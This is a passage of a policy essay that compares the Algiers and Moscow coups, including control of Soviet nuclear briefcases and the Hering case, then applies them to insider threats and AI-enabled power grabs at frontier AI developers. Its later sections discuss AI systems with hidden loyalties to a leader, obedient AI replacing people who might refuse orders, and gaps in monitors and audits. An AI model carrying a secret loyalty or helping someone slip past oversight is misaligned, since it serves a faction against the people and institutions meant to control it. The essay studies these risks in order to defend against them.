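It is less clear who could have ordered a nuclear strike over those three days. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, each had a terminal. The colonel testified that losing the president's terminal disabled the whole system, but a senior Soviet official said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Both accounts may be true if the system blocked an ordinary order but had a fallback in case an attack killed the leadership. Time's *Where Is the Football* (1992) reported that by then Yeltsin's set worked only together with another one.

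The plotters certainly had Yazov's terminal. Tsypkin counts Moiseev as a supporter too, which would have given them two of the three terminals. But the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected an article that had said the same, because the claim was unproven and Gorbachev denied it. Under the succession rules, officers could have activated a backup briefcase for Yanaev, but there is no evidence that they did.

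Well-informed sources told researchers that commanders further down, the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force, also agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. After Gorbachev's briefcase disappeared, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. The head of the rocket forces is said to have visibly lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles to reassure Washington, but the analyst Peter Pry thinks he recalled them so that officers could supervise the crews directly.

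During the crisis, the Soviet foreign minister said the missiles had stayed under the control of "the competent bodies" (Los Angeles Times, *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*, 1991). Senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about control of the missiles in Moscow on 2 September and was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021). There is no evidence that the plotters wanted to use the weapons. The more realistic danger was that, in a false alarm or a real attack, nobody would have known whose order was valid.

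Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers were strong and that the weakness was political. The KGB could isolate the president because it ran his telephones, and the General Staff gave way out of long habit and fear. Yeltsin later split up the KGB, putting bodyguards and government communications in separate agencies. President Vladimir Putin returned some functions to the KGB's main successor but kept his guards, communications and bunkers outside it, so its head cannot easily do what Kryuchkov did. This arrangement does not protect the country from the president himself.

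### Conviction, ambition and what a screen could have found

Both groups said they were saving their country, and there is good evidence that the Algiers group meant it. After the coup failed, Salan and Jouhaud joined an underground terrorist organisation that went on fighting for French Algeria, which would have made little sense if they had only wanted office. But the generals also had personal grievances. De Gaulle had removed Salan and Jouhaud from their posts in Algiers after they helped lead the 1958 revolt, and had replaced Challe in 1960.

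In Moscow the motives are harder to separate, because preserving the Soviet Union's old structure would also have kept Kryuchkov and Yazov in power. Their lie about Gorbachev's health doesn't prove they were cynical about the cause, since a sincere plotter might also lie to avoid a civil war. None of the leaders seems to have been trying to become a dictator, and they chose a weak man as their figurehead. The two coups are therefore better evidence about people who combine conviction with self-interest than about someone who simply wants to rule. Someone who did want that would probably also claim a noble cause, so his stated motives would not reveal his ambition.

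Ordinary reliability checks would have found little. These men had served for decades and passed many reviews, and each promotion had rewarded their ambition. Tsypkin writes that Yanaev was drunk throughout the coup. If he already drank heavily, a check for alcohol abuse might have picked him out, but he was the least formidable of the plotters.

A review of political records would have worked better in Algiers. It would have flagged Salan and Jouhaud, who had already taken part in one revolt, but it would have missed the leader, Challe. The Small Wars Journal describes him as de Gaulle's revered republican soldier and the general least involved in the plots that had troubled Algiers since 1958. The review would also have flagged some of the people who had brought de Gaulle to power, as well as General Jacques Massu, who helped lead the 1958 revolt but was not among the four generals who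 led the one in 1961. Screening for opposition to leaving Algeria would not have helped either, because so many officers shared that view.

Today's American nuclear programme screens for a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, a criterion that might have excluded three of the four generals. Salan and Jouhaud openly opposed the French bomb, and Zeller had ethical objections to it. They could have held those opinions without planning a coup, so excluding them would have been another case of catching someone for an unrelated reason, as with Ana Montes's false claim to a degree.

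Challe's conspiracy took shape as de Gaulle moved towards Algerian independence, and the Moscow plotters launched their coup about three weeks after the July conversation. Investigators would have had to notice a change of intention within weeks, in people whose authority or prestige could discourage questions.

### How the attempts collapsed

The generals in Algiers needed the rest of the army to join them, but most of it did not. The commanders in Oran and Constantine refused, according to Akarinohon's *Algiers putsch of 1961*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article. On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television in his wartime uniform and asked the French people and army to help him. He also took emergency powers under the constitution. Many conscripts heard him on transistor radios, and histories of the revolt commonly attribute much of its failure to their refusal to follow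 rebel officers. Tertrais says only that the generals had limited support in Algeria and even less in mainland France. The generals gave up at about 2 a.m. on 25 April.

In Moscow the plotters failed to detain Yeltsin, who had an elected government and parliament behind him. He resisted from the Russian parliament building, which crowds barricaded. KGB agents in the crowd reported that an attack would lead to bloodshed, according to TheCollector's *The August Coup*. The plotters planned an assault anyway, but it never took place. By most accounts, officers of Alpha, the KGB special unit assigned to lead it, refused. The speaker of the Soviet parliament had taken part in the plotters' discussions but would not join their committee. Yanaev's hands shook visibly on television when a young journalist asked him a blunt question.

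A coup is vulnerable to refusal because it needs many people to cooperate. If a plan depends on ten commanders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Real commanders, however, base their decisions on what they think the others will do, because it is dangerous to resist a coup that succeeds or to join one that fails. If they all expect the coup to succeed, all ten may obey.

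This is why both sides cared so much about broadcasting. The rebels in Algiers used the radio to make their victory look complete, and de Gaulle used his speech to tell every soldier at once that the government was still fighting. In Moscow, Yanaev's performance had the opposite effect to what the plotters wanted. A leader who could replace these commanders and soldiers with AI systems would have far less need to persuade them.

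People also find it easier to refuse an order when someone else with a good claim to authority tells them to refuse it. Thiry had an order from Paris that conflicted with Challe's. The Soviet officers at Foros had no such support, because the plotters had cut their lines to Moscow and to the president. They asked questions and tried to restore communications, but eventually packed up the briefcase as ordered. They were not disloyal, and it is hard to see what else three isolated officers could have done.

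Refusal to go along with a coup is not a dependable safeguard, and these two failures may make it look stronger than it is. In May 1958 rebel paratroopers took Corsica without resistance from the police who guarded it, and the government in Paris fell soon afterwards. Some of the same generals led the revolts in Algeria in 1958 and 1961. The 1958 revolt succeeded largely because the government had little authority left and many people wanted de Gaulle, but in 1961 the generals were challenging de Gaulle himself, who had recently won a referendum.

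### Nobody screens the president

American reliability rules do not cover the president, who has the most power over nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense applies its programme to the staff of its own organisations, and the president has no superior who could certify him. The selection rules in the department's *DODI 5210.87* (1998) do cover people who work around him, including his pilot and the commander of the naval facility at Camp David.

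In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch nuclear missiles, asked about this gap. He had a distinguished record of rescuing pilots in Vietnam. His training had convinced him that no single crew member could fire a missile, since two officers had to confirm the order and turn their keys together. But when an instructor mentioned a pre-emptive strike, he noticed that nobody had explained what checks applied to the president. He asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president.

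The instructor asked Hering to put the question in writing. Hering read his letter out in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017). In it, he said he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be placing blind faith in one man. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know the answer. It withheld his promotion, permanently disqualified him from its human reliability programme and took away his Top Secret clearance. After he lost his appeals, it forced him to retire, and he became a truck driver.

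The Air Force had a serious argument that an officer who might stop to judge the president weakens nuclear deterrence, which depends on an enemy believing that crews will carry out a valid order. The head of Strategic Air Command said that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn his keys but had each time added a condition, such as believing the order was legal or morally necessary. Hering denied saying this. If the general was right, the programme had found the trait it was meant to detect, but if Hering was right, it ended the career of a man who would have obeyed and wanted only to be told that a check existed.

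In Algiers and Moscow, officers limited the danger by refusing orders or delaying until they knew who had the right to give them. A nuclear force screens its launch crews partly to make sure they will not refuse or delay, with good reason, since a crew that refuses a lawful order could be as dangerous as one that obeys an unlawful one. But an organisation that selects more thoroughly for obedience also depends more on the person giving the orders.

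William Perry, a former US defence secretary, told Radiolab that nobody has the right to countermand the president's order to use nuclear weapons, even if every adviser in the room objects. The president can give the order without the defence secretary. The arrangement dates from the Cold War, when planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy American ones on the ground and leave a president only six or seven minutes to decide.

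Screening the president would be dangerous because whoever could declare an elected president unreliable could overrule the voters. In Moscow in 1991, that power would very likely have belonged to Kryuchkov. Perry and others have proposed limiting the launch decision instead. Perry would retire the land-based missiles, which create most of the time pressure, and he supported a bill requiring Congress to approve a first strike. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, liked the idea of more checks but worried that the bill would make enemies doubt America's resolve. Her objection is weaker for a first strike than for retaliation, because a president considering a first strike usually has more than six minutes to decide.

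At least one official seems to have shared Hering's worry while Hering was still appealing. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly grew so concerned about President Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told commanders to check any unusual order from the president with him first. If the story is true, Schlesinger had no clear legal authority to do this, and it would have worked only if officers had been willing to hesitate.

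## What the cases mean for frontier AI developers

James Schlesinger reportedly hoped that officers under Nixon would hesitate before following certain orders. A leader who could give orders to obedient AI systems would not have to worry about such hesitation. This is the main reason some researchers fear an AI-enabled power grab, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to take power illegitimately. Some of the people best placed to attempt one would work for frontier AI developers, the companies and projects that build the most capable AI systems.

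### How a few people could take power

The researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the threat in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the likeliest plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. People in all three groups already have authority, so they resemble the plotters of Algiers and Moscow more than Klaus Fuchs or Ana Montes. Three things could make a coup easier for them:

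- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An army, a government or a company could replace its staff with AI systems that obey the person in charge.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system could have a hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests while appearing to serve everyone.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves AI systems that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, planning or persuading.

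Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but the plotters still needed those battalions to obey. Forethought argues that automated forces would remove this need. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect if AI systems could do the strikers' work, and a new ruler could eventually replace even his own allies.

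Automation also reduces the number of people who might report a plot. As a made-up example, suppose a plot needs the knowing help of 50 employees, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. If the plot needs only five employees, the chance is about 23 per cent.

Developers are already handing much of their work to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents write more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that agents lead rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in a million of all records of agent activity. People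 still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that pursue aims of their own, but handing work to agents also leaves fewer employees who could notice a leader misusing the systems.

Forethought acknowledges that the scenario depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the first two dangers also require governments and armies to deploy AI in important roles. Armies have good reason to be careful, since a general who bought weapons loyal to somebody else would lose control of his own forces. Forethought replies that a war or an arms race could rush the decision to deploy.

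Rival developers with similar systems could check one another, and Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher if a single project is far ahead. AI systems might refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts, if developers trained them to do so and nobody could remove the training. Preventing its removal is hard because developers keep versions of their models with few safety restrictions for research and testing.

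Nobody has attempted such a coup, and its probability is unknown. The case for precautions is still fairly strong, because some of them would also protect a developer against theft and sabotage. Forethought suggests that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance to take power. Even a perfect test of intent would pass such people until the chance arose.

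### What developers say about insiders

Assessments published in 2026 treat both executives and ordinary staff as threats. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) rates foreign states as the most likely to tamper with an AI system and insiders as moderately likely. It singles out executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers have less authority, but some work directly on training and attract less attention than a chief executive would.

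Personnel-security specialists have tended to worry about insiders whom a hostile state or criminal group has recruited and directs. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, think these insiders have the greatest potential for harm. Conventional screening has a better chance of detecting them than of detecting an executive who acts for himself and has no handler, because contacts with a foreign intelligence service can leave traces.

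In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its security standard at the time and said that defending against them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

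In their guide to reporting such risks, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers provide a summary of background checks for high-risk jobs, a list of security violations and the number of staff flagged as a concern. Developers would also report how many people have each level of access, including access to models with reduced safety filters. The recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice, so outsiders have little basis for comparing companies' vetting. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving most of this information to regulators in confidence, because a malicious employee could use it. They also warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk.

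Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, applies its strictest recommendations once AI can replace a company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on staff "up to and including the company's CEO", whom most discussions of vetting do not cover.

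But Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It argues that if careful developers held back while others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's AI could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. The restrictions on chief executives could therefore still be only a recommendation when AI reaches that level.

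In the same roadmap, Anthropic sets itself the narrower goal that by 1 January 2027 it will keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. These searches are closer to the audits that could have exposed Leandro Aragoncillo than to a background check. They could catch a stable employee with a clean past, provided the misconduct looks different from the employee's normal work.

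### Two recent criminal cases

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to the Department of Justice, he copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies, including one he had founded. The evidence suggested mixed motives, since he stood to gain from his own company and had also promised to help China improve its computing power when he applied to a Chinese talent programme.

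In the second case, which is unproven, TechSpot reported that an OpenAI engineer arrested on 9 October 2026 was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and the accusation alone does not establish a motive.

Neither case shows how well screening would work against a power grab. Ding took information out of the company for use elsewhere, whereas an executive who wanted power could use the company's systems without removing anything. Ding also had undisclosed business interests, which a conflict-of-interest check can look for. If the allegation against the OpenAI engineer is true, the engineer was trying to hear conversations that an executive could have joined. These cases also have the same selection bias as the espionage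 data, and a quiet plotter with full authority might do nothing that looks like theft.

### Clearances for AI staff

Some security experts want governments to help vet people who work on advanced AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. Their proposals include vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, though the participants did not rank it among their ten most important priorities.

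The best argument for government vetting is that it can help developers stop foreign spies from stealing their models. Government investigators can search records that a company cannot see, and cleared staff can receive classified warnings about attempts to recruit them. Continuous vetting could also alert a developer to an employee's arrest or a suspicious payment.

Clearances would be much less useful against a domestic power grab, since the American guidelines have no criterion for ambition. The government also generally restricts clearances to citizens, while AI developers employ many researchers from abroad. Requiring clearances for all technical staff could exclude some of a developer's best people, much as a strict rule would have kept Rudolf Peierls out of the atomic bomb project.

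A clearance system would also give the government power over who may build advanced AI, which is a serious drawback if the head of state is trying to seize power. Officials could remove employees likely to resist and call the removals a security matter. The Oppenheimer case showed that officials can misuse a clearance system this way.

The evidence for vetting is too weak to justify vetting a whole company despite these problems. Martin and Mercer write that many personnel-security practices have only limited research support. A test with the polygraph's error rates would wrongly flag about 320 of the imaginary company's 2,000 staff. A more sensible policy would cover only people who can alter training, copy model weights or use unrestricted models. That group might be a small share of the staff, as it was in the atomic bomb project.

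### Legal limits on private screening

An American developer could not copy the government's polygraph screening, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests, or from punishing someone who refuses one. An employer can ask an employee to take a polygraph during an investigation into a specific loss, such as a theft, but only if it has reasonable suspicion of that employee and follows strict procedures. This exception does not help a company worried about a future coup, because no loss has occurred.

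The act exempts government employers and lets the federal government give polygraph tests to some contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes. Some employees of a developer with secret defence work might therefore face a polygraph, but the government would administer it. The act does not cover written personality tests, although other employment laws may limit them.

California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, also protects employees' politics. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers from making rules that bar employees from politics or control their political activities or affiliations. Employers also may not threaten to dismiss employees to make them follow or avoid a political course of action. A developer that dismissed people for campaigning to halt AI development would run a serious legal risk.

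These laws still allow developers to act on conduct. A developer can dismiss someone for stealing files, lying about a second job or changing a model without permission, whatever the person's politics. The laws therefore most restrict screening for conviction, which would probably work badly anyway.

### Whom a screen for conviction would remove

Supporters of stricter screening can point to Fuchs, whose politics helped to explain his spying. At an AI company, an employee with extreme views might steal a model, sabotage its training or help a leader whose cause they share. Developers cannot assume that every employee with strong principles is harmless, because Rodney Wilkinson, Edward Snowden and Ana Montes all acted at least partly on theirs. If one such person could do irreversible harm, a company might reasonably accept many false positives to keep that person out.

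The opposing argument is that the people most likely to refuse an illegitimate order also have strong convictions. A developer might label an employee a risk because she distrusts the chief executive, talks to outside critics or says she would refuse some kinds of work, but the same qualities might lead her to report a secret loyalty. A cautious company could easily treat her as the Air Force treated Harold Hering after he asked about launch orders.

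With the made-up figures above, if the company screened out half of the employees who would report a plot and hired people who would not, each employee's chance of reporting would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent. For a plot that needed five people, the chance of at least one report would fall from about 23 to about 12 per cent. The company might also have removed a plotter, but plotters are presumably far rarer than people who would object to a plot.

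Executives may also control the screen, since they usually choose the head of security, approve the criteria and decide what happens to people who fail. Vladimir Kryuchkov ran the agency that should have detected his own plot, and chief executives could have a similar advantage on a smaller scale. They could use a screen to find the staff most loyal to them without undergoing it.

Developers can check staff, including executives, for undisclosed employers, false statements, unexplained access and repeated breaches of security rules. On balance, they should not screen for political or moral conviction. Someone who does not report to the chief executive should oversee the process, and the board should review any decision to remove a person who has raised a safety concern. These checks would miss some committed insiders, including many with clean records, so developers also need to limit what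 such insiders could do.

### Shared control over training and access

The most direct limit is to divide authority. Forethought recommends that several people review the code used to develop a model and that different human teams control different stages of development, even once AI can do all the work. A developer could also require several approvals before anyone uses a model without safety restrictions. After Snowden's leaks, Congress told the NSA to apply the same principle to its most privileged administrators.

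Shared control slows research, which matters to competing companies. Technical staff routinely modify models, so requiring a second signature for every change would take a lot of time. A developer could reserve the strictest rules for its most capable models and for changes that affect many later systems.

Shared control fails if the second person is not independent. A chief executive might appoint both approvers, or dismiss one who refused. If the second approver were an AI system, a first approver who controlled it could give both approvals. The approvers should therefore report to different people, and the chief executive should not be able to replace one quickly without the board's consent. Even then, the two might share an aim, as Indira Gandhi's killers did.

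### Records that leaders cannot alter

A complete record of who changed a model, who used it and for what purpose could expose a plot without anyone having to judge motives. The central records Anthropic plans would be a step towards this. But a record protects against executives only if they cannot delete it, so an outside body would need to hold a copy or at least be able to detect changes.

Such records have other drawbacks. They put valuable secrets in one place, and intensive monitoring may discourage employees from discussing concerns with one another. Restricting who can search the records would help, especially if executives needed outside approval to look up a particular employee.

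Developers also have to review what they collect. A letter from Rep. Casar's office complained that an incident at Anthropic in April 2026 had gone undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing the records of its model tests only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, which lasted eleven months. Both cases suggest that a major gap can persist for months at a company that takes insider risk seriously, though neither involved a plot. A plot could be harder to detect than an accidental failure, because the plotter could try to keep people from looking.

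Some records can also protect the model itself. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The check could reveal that someone had swapped an approved model for another, but it would not help if the approved model already had a secret loyalty.

### Outside audits for secret loyalties

An alignment audit looks for hidden objectives in an AI system. Auditors can test its behaviour, study its internal workings and examine the data and code that produced it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining these audits with secure development systems, checks on training data and live monitoring that blocks harmful actions. They consider all four approaches badly underdeveloped. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence needed for the most sophisticated secret loyalties,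 but thought this could soon change.

Auditors need deep access, but developers have reasons to resist. Access would expose trade secrets to more people, any of whom might leak them, and a thorough audit could delay a release. Forethought suggests that if companies refuse full access, an internal team could examine everything while outsiders examine less. That compromise offers little protection against an executive who controls the internal team.

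How much a clean result shows also depends on the methods and information behind it. A leading developer may have better AI than its auditors do, so they could be unable to find a hidden loyalty. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It said it still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. They could learn more than occasional visitors, but would need funding and job security that the company's leaders did not control.

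### Protected reporting

Employees may see things that no auditor thinks to check, and they need a way to report what they see without going through the person they suspect. Anthropic has a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

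The legal protection has gaps. SB 53's main whistleblower provisions cover staff responsible for assessing or managing safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company might not be covered. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or property damage from certain kinds of incident, so an employee who found a model quietly favouring the chief executive could struggle to prove that this qualified. A law that explicitly covered secret loyalties and attempts to bypass controls would give that employee clearer protection.

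Reporting channels also receive mistaken and malicious claims, as the Defense Intelligence Agency found. Investigating them takes time and can harm innocent people, so a single report should lead to a discreet inquiry, not dismissal. The larger weakness is that automation leaves fewer witnesses. Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, but false alarms could expose confidential work, and a system with a secret loyalty would not send the alert.

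### Boards and governments

A board can remove a chief executive, at least in principle. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. The dispute was not about a coup, and the staff may have been right to back him, but the episode still shows that a board's legal authority can have little effect if employees and investors support the executive.

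In addition to its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board's members. An update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to brief the trust regularly. Briefings are useful only if they are complete, and trustees who depend on executives for information may learn of a problem too late. A board or trust could reduce this dependence by hiring its own technical staff and receiving audit results directly, but this would slow decisions and give more people access to secrets.

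Company rules can also change quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to keep its models' risks acceptably low regardless of what competitors did, and it revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, but a rule that a company can rewrite is a weak limit on the people who run it.

Governments can impose rules that executives cannot remove. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. The European Union's code of practice calls for protection against insider threats, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Stronger rules would need inspectors who understand the technology well enough to challenge the companies, and they are scarce and expensive.

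Government oversight is also risky if the government wants the systems for itself. Forethought therefore recommends dividing oversight among the executive, legislature and courts, and buying military AI from several independent developers. It also advises against merging frontier projects into a single national one unless other dangers make this necessary. A single project might be easier to guard against foreign spies, but whoever controlled it would have no rival able to check its systems.
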